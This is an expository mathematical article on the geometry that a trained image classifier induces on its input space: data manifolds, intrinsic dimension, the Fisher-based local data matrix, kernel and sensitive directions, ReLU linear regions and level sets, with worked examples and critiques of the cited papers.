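# The geometry a trained classifier gives to its input space: submanifolds, tangent spaces and directions off the data manifold

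## Classifiers, data manifolds and tangent spaces

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Most are now neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives a high probability to the right class on a set of labelled examples. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function that we can study with calculus and linear algebra. Its output usually changes when the input moves slightly in one of a few directions, and hardly changes in the rest. The geometry of the input space concerns how those few directions vary from one image to the next, and how they compare with the directions in which real images differ.

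The usual test case is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Each picture is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in the input space R^784, the space of all lists of 784 numbers. Most points in it look nothing like handwriting, and choosing every pixel at random produces grey static. In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) describe the data as a thin region inside a space that is mostly noise.

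### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space near each of its points. A circle is a manifold of dimension 1, and a sphere (the surface of a ball) is a manifold of dimension 2. A manifold inside a larger space is a submanifold of that space. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, define the tangent space at a point as the vector space of all infinitesimal directions in which a curve within the manifold can pass through that point. This is the tangent line for a circle and the tangent plane for a sphere.

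The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data lie on or near a submanifold of far lower dimension than the input space. If the handwritten 3s form such a submanifold, its tangent space at a particular 3 contains small changes like slanting the digit or thickening the stroke. Brightening one pixel in the corner moves the image off the submanifold. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) explains why the set of natural images must be curved. A flat set would contain the midpoint of any two of its members, but the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image.

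*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two arguments for the manifold hypothesis from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and co-authors. The first is that every natural image has close neighbours reachable by a gentle transformation, such as a change of contrast. The second is that almost all natural images lie in a tiny part of pixel space, since random pixels almost never make a picture.

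Pope and colleagues then estimated the dimension d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. These distances depend on d because the number of data points within distance r of a given point on a d-dimensional set grows like r^d. For MNIST they got 7 using three neighbours and 13 using twenty. As a check, they generated artificial dog pictures from ten free numbers, and the estimates were about ten.

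Other methods give different estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to MNIST's images of the digit 1. Seven gave between 8 and 15 dimensions, and the eighth gave 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, and found between 66 and 120 dimensions, depending on the digit. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the common nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the dimension rises. The small figures are therefore better read as lower bounds. Even 120 is less than a sixth of the 784 pixels in each image, so the data can still be called low-dimensional, though any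 particular estimate is doubtful.

Data can be low-dimensional without forming a manifold, and Jones and Lanners think the manifold hypothesis has the wrong name. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no branching points. Three lines meeting in a Y are therefore not a manifold, although they are as low-dimensional as a curve. A sphere of 999,999 dimensions inside a million-dimensional space is a manifold despite its high dimension. They think most real data branch and vary in dimension.

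Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that images lie on several separate manifolds, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. An 8 and a 1 probably don't vary in equally many ways, and turning a 2 gradually into an 8 probably means passing through shapes that are neither. To test whether the manifolds are separate, they used generative models that map a connected set continuously into image space, so each model's possible outputs form a connected set. Training one model per digit, with the same amount of computation as one model for all ten, improved a standard image-quality score from 19.1 to 13.5 (lower is better). Training the separate models on random groups of images instead worsened the score to 23.7. This rules out the extra parameters as the cause of the improvement, but one digit may be easier to imitate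 than ten, whether or not their manifolds are connected.

*Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits onto some smooth two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion, provided the surface can have as many holes and be as contorted as the data require. Since every dataset is finite, a testable version of the manifold hypothesis needs limits on the surface's volume, how much it bends and how close its distant parts can come to each other. With those reservations, the data manifold is defined, independently of any classifier, as the low-dimensional set on or near which real data lie, including any branches and separate pieces.

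### From pixels to probabilities

A digit classifier is a map from R^784 to ten probabilities, and in general a classifier maps R^n to C probabilities, one per class. The network first computes C unrestricted scores s_1, ..., s_C, the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_C)).

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

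A small change δ to an image x is a list of 784 numbers. The Jacobian of the probabilities at x is a matrix J with ten rows and 784 columns. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which p_i changes as pixel j gets brighter. Adding δ to x changes the probabilities by Jδ to first order, meaning that the error shrinks faster than δ does.

The rank of J is the number of independent ways the probabilities can respond to small changes in the input. The kernel of J is the set of δ for which Jδ = 0, and its dimension is n minus the rank. The ten probabilities sum to 1, so any nine of them determine the tenth and the rank is at most 9. With n = 784, the kernel therefore has at least 784 − 9 = 775 dimensions.

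Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, write the same fact as a formula. If J_s is the Jacobian of the logits, p the column of probabilities and P the diagonal matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, then

J = (P − p pᵀ) J_s.

The factor in brackets cancels exactly those changes that raise every logit by the same amount, which is where the missing dimension goes.

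Directions in the kernel are called kernel directions here. Grementieri and Fioresi call them noise directions, as do Novelli and colleagues, but that name implies something about what kind of image lies along them. The directions perpendicular to the kernel make up the sensitive subspace D_x, which has dimension at most C − 1 and is the image of a matrix G(x), the local data matrix. "Sensitive" means only that the first-order response is not zero; it may be minute. A kernel direction at x may not be one at a nearby image, because J changes from point to point.

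### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

J changes in an unusually simple way for networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) with ReLUs. For a given input, each unit is either active, so its ReLU leaves its value unchanged, or inactive, so its output is zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a chain of affine maps and is therefore affine itself.

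*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a small network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. The first layer computes x, y and −y. Where x is positive and y is larger than x, −y is negative, so its ReLU replaces it with zero. The second layer then computes y − x, y and 0, and the output subtracts y from y − x, so the network equals −x on that whole wedge of the plane. In other wedges, other units are active and another formula holds.

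*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes the general case. Each input lies in a flat-sided convex region on which the logits equal Vx + a, where the matrix V and vector a are constant within the region. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality to the region's definition. The same description applies to networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling.

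These regions are the linear regions of the network. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of the term in the literature, which give counts between three and seven for their small example. A loose definition is enough to describe the geometry of a classifier: a linear region is a part of input space on which the logits are an affine function of the input. The Jacobian of the logits is the constant matrix V inside such a region, but it can jump at the boundary, where the ordinary derivative may not exist.

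### Foliations and leaves

A sensitive subspace is defined at a single point. Such subspaces give rise to submanifolds only if those at neighbouring points fit together, which is easiest to picture in the plane.

The vector field that assigns (−y, x) to each point (x, y) of the plane is perpendicular to the line from the origin. A point that always moves along this field travels round a circle centred on the origin. These circles never cross, and together they fill the plane except for the origin, where the vector is zero. A division of a space into non-overlapping connected submanifolds like this is called a foliation, and each submanifold is a leaf. Grementieri and Fioresi use this example and a three-dimensional one, in which the plane at each point is perpendicular to the radius and the leaves are concentric spheres.

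Mathematicians use "distribution" for a rule that assigns a subspace to every point. This meaning is unrelated to probability distributions, which also appear in this subject, so "subspace assignment" is less ambiguous. In the circle example, the assigned subspace is the tangent line to the circle. In a classifier, it can be either the sensitive subspace D_x or the kernel.

Those two choices give different curves for the toy function x² + y². Its Jacobian is (2x, 2y), so at every point except the origin, the sensitive direction points directly away from the origin and the kernel direction is tangent to the circle centred there. The kernel directions form circles on which the output is constant, and the sensitive directions form rays along which it grows. Each family covers the plane except the origin, and every ray meets every circle at a right angle.

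In the plane, a smoothly varying field of lines is always tangent to a family of curves. With subspaces of two or more dimensions, there may be no surfaces, called leaves, whose tangent spaces are the assigned subspaces. The dimension of the subspace may also drop at some points, as it does at the origin in the toy example. A digit classifier assigns a subspace of up to nine dimensions to each point of a 784-dimensional space, so its leaves may not exist.

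### Perturbations and the word "off"

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen to make the classifier err. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, require that the most probable class at x + δ is not the correct class of x and that the size of δ stays within a fixed bound ε. For small colour photographs, a common bound is 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel value, a change people rarely notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On MNIST, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work on defences.

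Random noise is chosen without reference to the classifier. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, model it by drawing a direction uniformly at random in input space and measuring how far along it the predicted class changes. For affine classifiers, they proved that this distance is typically of the order of √n times the smallest distance in any direction, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a digit image with 784 pixels, √n is 28. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

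Three questions are open for a trained classifier: whether the model divides input space into submanifolds, how to compute the tangent spaces of those submanifolds and of the data manifold, and what lies off the manifold. The third is ambiguous because Grementieri and Fioresi also use "data manifold" for a leaf that the model determines. An off-manifold perturbation in the data-based sense has a component perpendicular to the data manifold, while an off-leaf perturbation is along the kernel directions. A perturbation can be off in one sense but not the other.

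## The local data matrix and the tangent space it gives

The local data matrix G(x) has the sensitive subspace D_x as its image, and it also measures how strongly the prediction responds to a change in the input along each direction. It is a variant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a probability distribution changes when its parameters change. In machine learning those parameters are usually the weights, but G(x) keeps the weights fixed and treats the pixels as the parameters.

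### Definition

Let g_i be the gradient of log p_i at x. It is a column of n numbers, one per pixel, and each number is the rate at which log p_i changes as that pixel gets brighter. Grementieri and Fioresi define

G(x) = p_1 g_1 g_1ᵀ + ... + p_C g_C g_Cᵀ.

G(x) is a weighted average of the C matrices g_i g_iᵀ, each n-by-n. The weights are the classifier's own probabilities, so G(x) does not depend on the correct label of x. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) discusses a common shortcut for the usual Fisher matrix, which keeps only the term for the given label. On a single image, that shortcut would leave a rank-one matrix, with only one sensitive direction.

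The matrix dates from at least 2011, although Grementieri and Fioresi present it as new. Ruiz, Jarman and colleagues computed it from a trained two-class network in *The role of Fisher information in primary data space for neighbourhood mapping* (2011), and they cite related work from 2001. They used it to measure distances between data points, then classified each point by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours. The data were two clouds with the same centre and different widths. In 40 dimensions with three neighbours, the new distance classified 94.2% of points correctly, while ordinary distance managed 51.6%, barely better than guessing. In five dimensions ordinary distance did better, by 87.4% to 73.6%. A distance built from G(x) can only be as good as the network's probability estimates, which Ruiz and colleagues note were much better in high dimensions.

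### Splitting the matrix into two factors

The logarithm of the softmax formula is log p_i = s_i − log(exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_C)). If a_i is the gradient of the logit s_i, differentiating gives

g_i = a_i − ā, where ā = p_1 a_1 + ... + p_C a_C.

So each g_i is a logit gradient minus the mean logit gradient, and G(x) is the covariance matrix of the logit gradients when class i counts in proportion to p_i. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, describe it as the variance of the Jacobian. Multiplying out the brackets leaves the sum of the p_i a_i a_iᵀ, minus āāᵀ. The vectors a_i are the rows of the logit Jacobian J_s, so in matrix form

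G(x) = J_sᵀ (P − p pᵀ) J_s.

The outer factor J_s contains the derivatives of the logits. The middle factor depends only on the predicted probabilities (ten for a digit classifier), so it is the same for any two networks that predict the same probabilities.

### Distances between predictions

All possible predictions for C classes form a simplex, the set of lists of C non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For three classes it is a triangle. The Fisher metric on the simplex gives a small change (dp_1, ..., dp_C) the squared length

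dp_1²/p_1 + ... + dp_C²/p_C.

A change to a small probability therefore adds more to the squared length than an equal change to a large one. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.0002. *Learning Riemannian Metrics* (2012) cites a theorem by Čencov that singles out this metric by its invariance under transformations that preserve statistical information.

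Pulling this metric back to input space means giving a small step δ the length of the change it causes in the prediction. To first order, the step changes p_i by p_i g_iᵀδ, so the formula gives a squared length equal to the sum of the p_i (g_iᵀδ)², which is δᵀG(x)δ. G(x) is therefore the Fisher metric pulled back from the simplex, as *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (Tron, Fioresi and colleagues, 2024) points out. It is not a true metric on the whole input space, because kernel directions get length zero.

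The same quantity approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the predictions at x and x + δ, it is the sum of p_i(x) times log p_i(x) − log p_i(x + δ). To second order in δ,

log p_i(x + δ) = log p_i(x) + g_iᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_i δ,

where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_i. Two sums now matter:

- The sum of the p_i g_i is zero. Each p_i g_i is the gradient of p_i, and the probabilities always add up to 1.
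- The sum of the p_i H_i is −G(x). Each p_i H_i equals the second derivatives of p_i minus p_i g_i g_iᵀ, and the second derivatives of the p_i also add up to zero.

What remains is

KL = ½ δᵀG(x)δ, with an error of third order in δ.

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) expresses this by calling G(x) the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the KL with respect to δ, since the second-order term of a Taylor expansion uses half the Hessian. Grementieri and Fioresi's preprint and journal version both omit the ½. A two-class example confirms the factor. If the logits differ by t, then G = 1/4 at t = 0. Moving to t = 0.2 changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.55 and 0.45, and the exact KL is 0.00499. The formula gives 0.005 with the ½ and 0.01 without it. The omission doesn't affect their theorem, because δᵀGδ is zero for the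 same directions either way, but it would double any predicted change in the output.

The eigenvectors of G(x) are perpendicular directions that the matrix only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. A step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ produces a KL divergence of about ½ε²λ. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* to find the short step that changes the prediction most, which lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

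### Rank, image and kernel

For any direction u, uᵀG(x)u is the sum of p_i (g_iᵀu)² over the classes. No term is negative, and every p_i is positive because softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the sum is zero only if g_iᵀu = 0 for every class. The kernel of G(x) therefore consists of the directions perpendicular to all the g_i. The Jacobian J has the same kernel, because the gradient of p_i is p_i g_i.

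G(x) is symmetric, so its image is the orthogonal complement of its kernel. This image is the span of g_1, ..., g_C, which is the sensitive subspace D_x. G(x) therefore has the same rank as J, at most C − 1.

The table gives the bound, C − 1, for MNIST and two collections of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand classes). Grementieri and Fioresi's own table lists the bounds as 10, 10 and 1,000, which are the values of C, although they prove that the rank is less than C.

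| Dataset | Input dimension n | Classes C | Largest possible dimension of D_x | Smallest possible dimension of the kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9 | 775 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 9 | 3,063 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 999 | 149,529 |

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) concludes that an adversarial perturbation can affect the output only through its component in the subspace with nonzero eigenvalues. This holds only for infinitesimal perturbations, because the subspace changes from point to point.

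If leaves exist, D_x is the tangent space of the leaf through x, and directions in the kernel of G(x) point off the leaf. The definition of G(x) uses only the classifier and the input x, so it doesn't guarantee that D_x agrees with the tangent space of the data manifold.

### Computing the subspace

It is unnecessary to form G(x), and for large images it is hardly practical. For ImageNet the matrix has about 22.7 billion entries and would take up some 90 gigabytes in ordinary single precision. The logit Jacobian J_s has about 150 million entries and fits in 0.6 gigabytes. It contains everything needed to find D_x:

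1. Run the image through the network, then do one backward pass per logit. A backward pass is the standard procedure for computing the gradient of one output with respect to all inputs, so C passes give the C rows of J_s.
2. Average the rows, and subtract the average from each of them. Call the result M.
3. Take the thin singular value decomposition M = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 in input space. The diagonal matrix S contains a singular value for each, which measures how strongly the logits, relative to their average, respond to that direction.
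4. Keep the columns of V whose singular values exceed a small threshold. They form a basis of D_x. At least one column always drops out, because the rows of M add up to zero.
5. To split any direction u into two parts, let V_r be the matrix of the columns kept. The sensitive part is V_r V_rᵀ u, and the rest of u lies in the kernel.

Grementieri and Fioresi project with the Jacobian of log p, whose rows are the g_i. This amounts to subtracting the probability-weighted mean ā in step 2. Subtracting the plain average gives the same subspace, since in both cases the rows span the same space as the differences a_i − a_j between logit gradients. The advantage of the plain average is that the probabilities don't affect the singular values.

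Anyone who also wants the eigenvalues of G(x) can get them from a C-by-C matrix. Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both do so. If L is the matrix with rows g_iᵀ, then G = LᵀPL, and the small matrix

B = P^½ L Lᵀ P^½

has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If w is an eigenvector of B, then LᵀP^½w is an eigenvector of G(x) with the same eigenvalue. For a digit classifier B is a 10-by-10 matrix. Zhang and colleagues give the running time as proportional to nC² + C³, compared with n³ for the full matrix, which on MNIST is a difference of about 6,000 times.

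These steps use the gradients of the logits and never divide by a probability. G(x) is also the sum of the matrices ∇p_i ∇p_iᵀ / p_i, which uses the gradients of the probabilities, but Tron and colleagues warn that this form is numerically unstable on data points, where some probabilities are close to zero. For example, if a class's logit is 110 below the top one, single precision rounds its probability to exactly zero and its term becomes 0/0, while the logit gradients at the same input are still finite.

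In Grementieri and Fioresi's journal version, every numerical estimate of the rank of G(x) was above C − 1, which their proof rules out. Rounding probably explains this too. On MNIST, at least 775 of the 784 eigenvalues should be zero, but in a computed matrix they are tiny nonzero numbers, and a rank routine may count some of them. The matrix M has only ten rows, so its computed rank can't exceed ten, whatever the threshold.

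### A small eigenvalue is not a lost dimension

A three-class classifier on R³ with logits (x_1, x_2, 0) is simple enough to work out by hand. The third coordinate affects nothing, so it is a kernel direction everywhere. In the other two coordinates, G is

| | x_1 | x_2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x_1 | p_1(1 − p_1) | −p_1 p_2 |
| x_2 | −p_1 p_2 | p_2(1 − p_2) |

At the origin, all three probabilities are 1/3. The diagonal entries are 2/9, the others are −1/9, and the eigenvalues are 1/3 and 1/9. The eigenvalue 1/3 belongs to the direction (1, −1, 0), which raises one logit and lowers the other.

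At x_1 = 4.585 and x_2 = 0, p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The diagonal entries are 0.0196 and 0.0099, and the others are −0.0098. The eigenvalues are about 0.026 and 0.004, smaller than at the origin by factors of 13 and 29, but the sensitive subspace is still the whole plane of x_1 and x_2. The product of the two eigenvalues is p_1 p_2 p_3, which is never zero, so the rank is 2 at every point of R³.

At x_1 = 20 the eigenvalues are about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A program that counts eigenvalues above 10⁻⁶ would find rank 0 there. The singular values from step 3 are 1 and 0.58 at all three inputs and give the correct rank each time.

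The factorisation explains why this happens in any softmax classifier. For a vector v of C numbers, vᵀ(P − p pᵀ)v is the variance of its entries under the probabilities p. If all the probabilities are positive, this variance is zero only when the entries are all equal. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, prove this as a lemma and conclude that only the logit Jacobian can lower the rank. Higher confidence shrinks the eigenvalues but doesn't lower the rank. Sun shows that the eigenvalues of P − p pᵀ add up to 1 − (p_1² + ... + p_C²), which is 0.67 at the origin of the example and 0.04 at the second point. As the prediction approaches certainty, this sum goes to zero, and so do the eigenvalues of G(x) unless the logits become steeper at the same time.

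Despite their lemma, Tron and Fioresi, who measured the eigenvalues on several datasets, treat small eigenvalues on the training images as evidence that those images lie near points where the rank drops. The three-class example is a counterexample, since its eigenvalues become arbitrarily small although the rank never drops. They may still be right about MNIST, because a ReLU network can lose rank, for instance where fewer than C − 1 units of some layer are active. One could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the singular values of M on training images with those on other inputs.

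### The trace as a stand-in for rank

The trace of G(x) is the sum of its eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the p_i ‖g_i‖². Grementieri and Fioresi propose it as a "soft version" of the rank because the rank is so sensitive to rounding. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units on MNIST, and found that the mean trace fell towards the end of training. In the journal version, which measures the trace on 1,000 fixed images, it is almost zero at convergence for many of them.

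Their preprint uses the trace to judge whether the rank has changed during training. Before training, the gradients point in random directions, so the rank should be C − 1 almost everywhere. As long as the mean trace is above its starting value, they can be confident that the number of nonzero eigenvalues hasn't changed. Once it falls below that value, they expect the rank to vary from point to point. So they ran their experiments on a partly trained network, saved after ten passes through the training data, when the mean trace was close to its starting value. The journal version omits the comparison with the starting value, but it still uses the partly trained network and treats the trace as a soft rank.

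The size of the trace does not indicate the rank. In the three-class example, the trace drops from 0.44 at the origin to 0.03 at the confident point, while the rank stays at 2. With logits (3x_1, 0, 0) instead, the trace at the origin rises to 2 but the rank falls to 1. The trace also depends on units. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the trace by 65,025 but leaves the rank unchanged.

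A few uncertain images can also dominate a mean over images. Zhang and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of G(x) on CIFAR-10 images for several networks. For VGG16, the mean was 0.09, but the mean of the reciprocals was 97,686, so at least one image must have had a largest eigenvalue of about 0.00001 or less, nearly four orders of magnitude below the mean.

The trace measures overall sensitivity. If every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ, the expected KL divergence is about ½σ² times the trace. Growing confidence would by itself produce the fall in the trace that Grementieri and Fioresi observed, since training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. Their constant-rank assumption may well hold for the fully trained network too, but the trace can't show whether it does.

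### Which classes are easy to reach

The eigenvectors of G(x) are directions in pixel space and do not correspond to particular classes. Tron and colleagues instead use the gradients of the class probabilities. The gradient of p_k, written e_k, is the direction in which the probability of class k rises fastest. Any C − 1 of these gradients span D_x, and they form a basis of it when the rank is C − 1. Geometers call this basis a moving frame because it changes from point to point. In their experiments, Tron and colleagues compute e_aᵀ G(x) e_b for every pair of classes a and b. On MNIST this gives a 10-by-10 matrix, which they display as a coloured grid.

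They interpret a large diagonal entry as a sign that the class's probability is easy to change from that input. A negative off-diagonal entry means that raising one of the two classes' probabilities will most likely lower the other. One of their MNIST images is a 2 with a noticeable entry for class 3, and the drawing could pass for part of a 3. Another 2 has a loop at the bottom and a noticeable entry for class 8. One CIFAR-10 picture of a dog has cat as an easily reached class. For a second dog, frog is also easily reached, perhaps because of a green cloth around the dog's neck.

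The diagonal entries can be checked in the three-class example, where the distances to the other classes are known. At p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), classes 2 and 3 are equally improbable, but the diagonal entry for class 2 is about 2.6 times the one for class 3. Class 2 is also closer. Its probability equals that of class 1 after a step of length 3.24, compared with 4.59 for class 3. This is because a step towards class 2 can raise x_2 and lower x_1 together, whereas a step towards class 3 can only lower x_1, since the third logit is fixed at 0.

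Comparing the entries between images is less reliable, because Tron and colleagues do not scale the vectors e_k to length 1, and higher confidence shrinks both these vectors and G(x). Between the origin and the confident point of the example, the diagonal entry for class 1 falls by a factor of nearly 1,600, while the eigenvalues of G fall by a factor of less than 30. The matrices are therefore better suited to ranking the classes around one image than to deciding which of two images is closer to a change of label. Even around one image they are a local measure. Tron and colleagues illustrate them with a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images but do not count how often the class with the largest entry is the nearest one.

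## Level sets: inputs the classifier cannot tell apart

A level set of a classifier is the set of all inputs to which it assigns exactly the same class probabilities. Every input belongs to exactly one level set, so any classifier, trained or not, divides the whole input space into level sets. Two images that a network classifies as zeros with probabilities of 99.78% and 99.79% lie on different level sets even though their predicted class is the same. The region of input space classified as zero contains infinitely many level sets.

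### When a level set is a submanifold

Any function divides its input space into level sets, but these may not be submanifolds of the same dimension. For example, the level sets of x² + y² are circles, except the one at the origin, which is a single point. By the regular value theorem, a level set of a continuously differentiable map from R^n to R^k is a submanifold of dimension n − k if the Jacobian has rank k at every point of the set. This is because, near each such point, the k independent equations determine k of the coordinates as smooth functions of the other n − k.

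In a classifier, the C − 1 logit differences s_1 − s_C, ..., s_(C−1) − s_C can serve as the k equations, because they determine all the probabilities and can be independent. A level set therefore has n − C + 1 dimensions (775 for MNIST) wherever the rank is C − 1. If the rank is a smaller number r throughout a neighbourhood, the constant rank theorem gives a dimension of n − r there. In both cases the tangent space of the level set at x is the kernel of G(x). So where the rank is constant, the kernel directions always form the tangent spaces of submanifolds, but the sensitive directions may not.

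Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel call this division the kernel foliation in *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (2022). Its leaves are the connected pieces of the level sets, so the output is constant along each leaf. The paper plots the foliation for a small network with two inputs, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network has a single output p with gradient (J_1, J_2). Rotating the gradient by 90 degrees gives the kernel direction (J_2, −J_1), and following this direction step by step traces out a leaf.

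The plot has a singular point near (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient is zero. By their account, the leaf at such a point has two dimensions. The kernel is two-dimensional there, but the level set probably isn't. The target values are 0 at two opposite corners of the square and 1 at the other two, so the singular point is probably a saddle. The level set through an ordinary saddle consists of two crossing curves, so it is not a manifold at the crossing.

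### Flat pieces and creases in ReLU networks

The regular value theorem doesn't cover a whole ReLU network, because the derivatives jump at the boundaries between linear regions. Inside a region, however, the logits equal Vx + a. If δ is a kernel direction at x, then Vδ is a column of C equal numbers, so moving from x to x + δ changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This holds exactly, not just to first order, for a step of any length that stays inside the region, so the part of a level set within one region is flat.

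To see what happens at a boundary, take two regions that share a flat piece of boundary, and let ν be the unit vector perpendicular to it. The logits equal V_1 x + a_1 on one side and V_2 x + a_2 on the other. Since the network is continuous, both formulas hold on the boundary itself. Subtracting one from the other at two boundary points x and x′ gives (V_2 − V_1)(x − x′) = 0. The difference V_2 − V_1 thus sends every vector parallel to the boundary to zero, which is only possible if

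V_2 − V_1 = u νᵀ

for some column u of C numbers. The Jacobian changes by a matrix of rank one, and the change has no effect on vectors parallel to the boundary.

A level set therefore usually continues across the boundary between two regions. Suppose that a digit classifier has rank 9 in the first region, so its kernel there has 775 dimensions, and that some kernel direction crosses the boundary. The kernel directions parallel to the boundary then form a 774-dimensional space, which also lies in the second region's kernel. That kernel has at least 775 dimensions too, so it must also contain a direction that leads away from the boundary into the second region. The level set continues in that direction, and its two flat pieces meet along a 774-dimensional edge, like the halves of a creased sheet of paper.

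A two-class network with logits ReLU(x) + y and 0 has this crease. Where x is negative, the first logit is y, so the level sets are horizontal lines. Where x is positive, the first logit is x + y, so the level sets slope down at 45 degrees. The level set where the first logit is 1 runs horizontally from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), then down to (1, 0).

The argument works only if the rank is C − 1 in the first region. If the first logit is just ReLU(x), the half-plane where x is negative belongs to one level set, which ends at the boundary. The argument can also fail at corners where more than two regions meet. For example, a ReLU network with two logits can compute |x| − |y| as the first. The rank is then 1 in all four quadrants, but the level set through the origin is a pair of crossing lines.

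### Tracing a level set

Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, derive level sets from distance. They choose a metric on the network's outputs and pull it back to the inputs, as with G(x). The result is degenerate, meaning that some directions have length zero. A null curve moves only in these directions, so its length is zero. Two inputs are equivalent if the distance between them, measured along the shortest connecting curves, is zero. The choice of output metric doesn't affect which inputs are equivalent, because the pullback of any true metric gives zero length to exactly the directions in the kernel of J.

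They prove that two inputs are equivalent exactly when a curve of constant output connects them. An equivalence class is therefore one connected piece of a level set. They illustrate this with the Ackley function, a standard test function with many dips. Its contour plot has four closed curves at one height, which form a single level set but four equivalence classes. Likewise, two images with identical probabilities may have no constant-output path between them.

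The proof assumes smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU, and weight matrices of full rank. Full-rank matrices do not guarantee that the whole network has constant rank if one layer widens the representation and a later one narrows it. A counterexample is a network from the companion paper with two inputs, two hidden layers of five units and one output. It closely learned the function exp(x² + y² − 2), which has a minimum at the origin, so the network's gradient must vanish somewhere nearby, whatever the rank of its matrices.

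That companion paper, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021), gives a method for tracing a one-dimensional class:

1. Compute the pulled-back metric at the current input and find its eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.
2. Reverse that eigenvector if it points back towards the previous input, because numerical routines may return either sign.
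3. Take a step of length δ along it, then start again from the new input.

Each step follows a straight tangent, so it moves slightly off a curved level set. The level sets of exp(x² + y² − 2) are circles, and each step of length δ adds δ² to the squared radius. Starting from (0.25, 0.25), Benfenati and Marta took 1.5 million steps of length 0.000002 and traced a closed circle on which the network's output stayed at 0.154072. With steps of length 0.05, the curve soon drifted off the level set. If the level sets were exact circles, 150 steps of that length would double the radius from 0.35 to 0.71.

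They also trained networks to predict the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume, where the true level sets are curves of constant temperature. The method recovered the right curve from a well-trained network and a wrong one from a poorly trained network. The wrong curve was still a level set of the function the poorly trained network had learned, even though that function was inaccurate.

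Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extend the method to ReLU networks and to classes of many dimensions. For MNIST they give the dimension as 784 − 10 = 774, which is correct for inputs with identical logits, but for inputs with identical probabilities it is 775. Such a set has too many dimensions for a program to cover with a grid, so at each step they choose a random combination of kernel directions.

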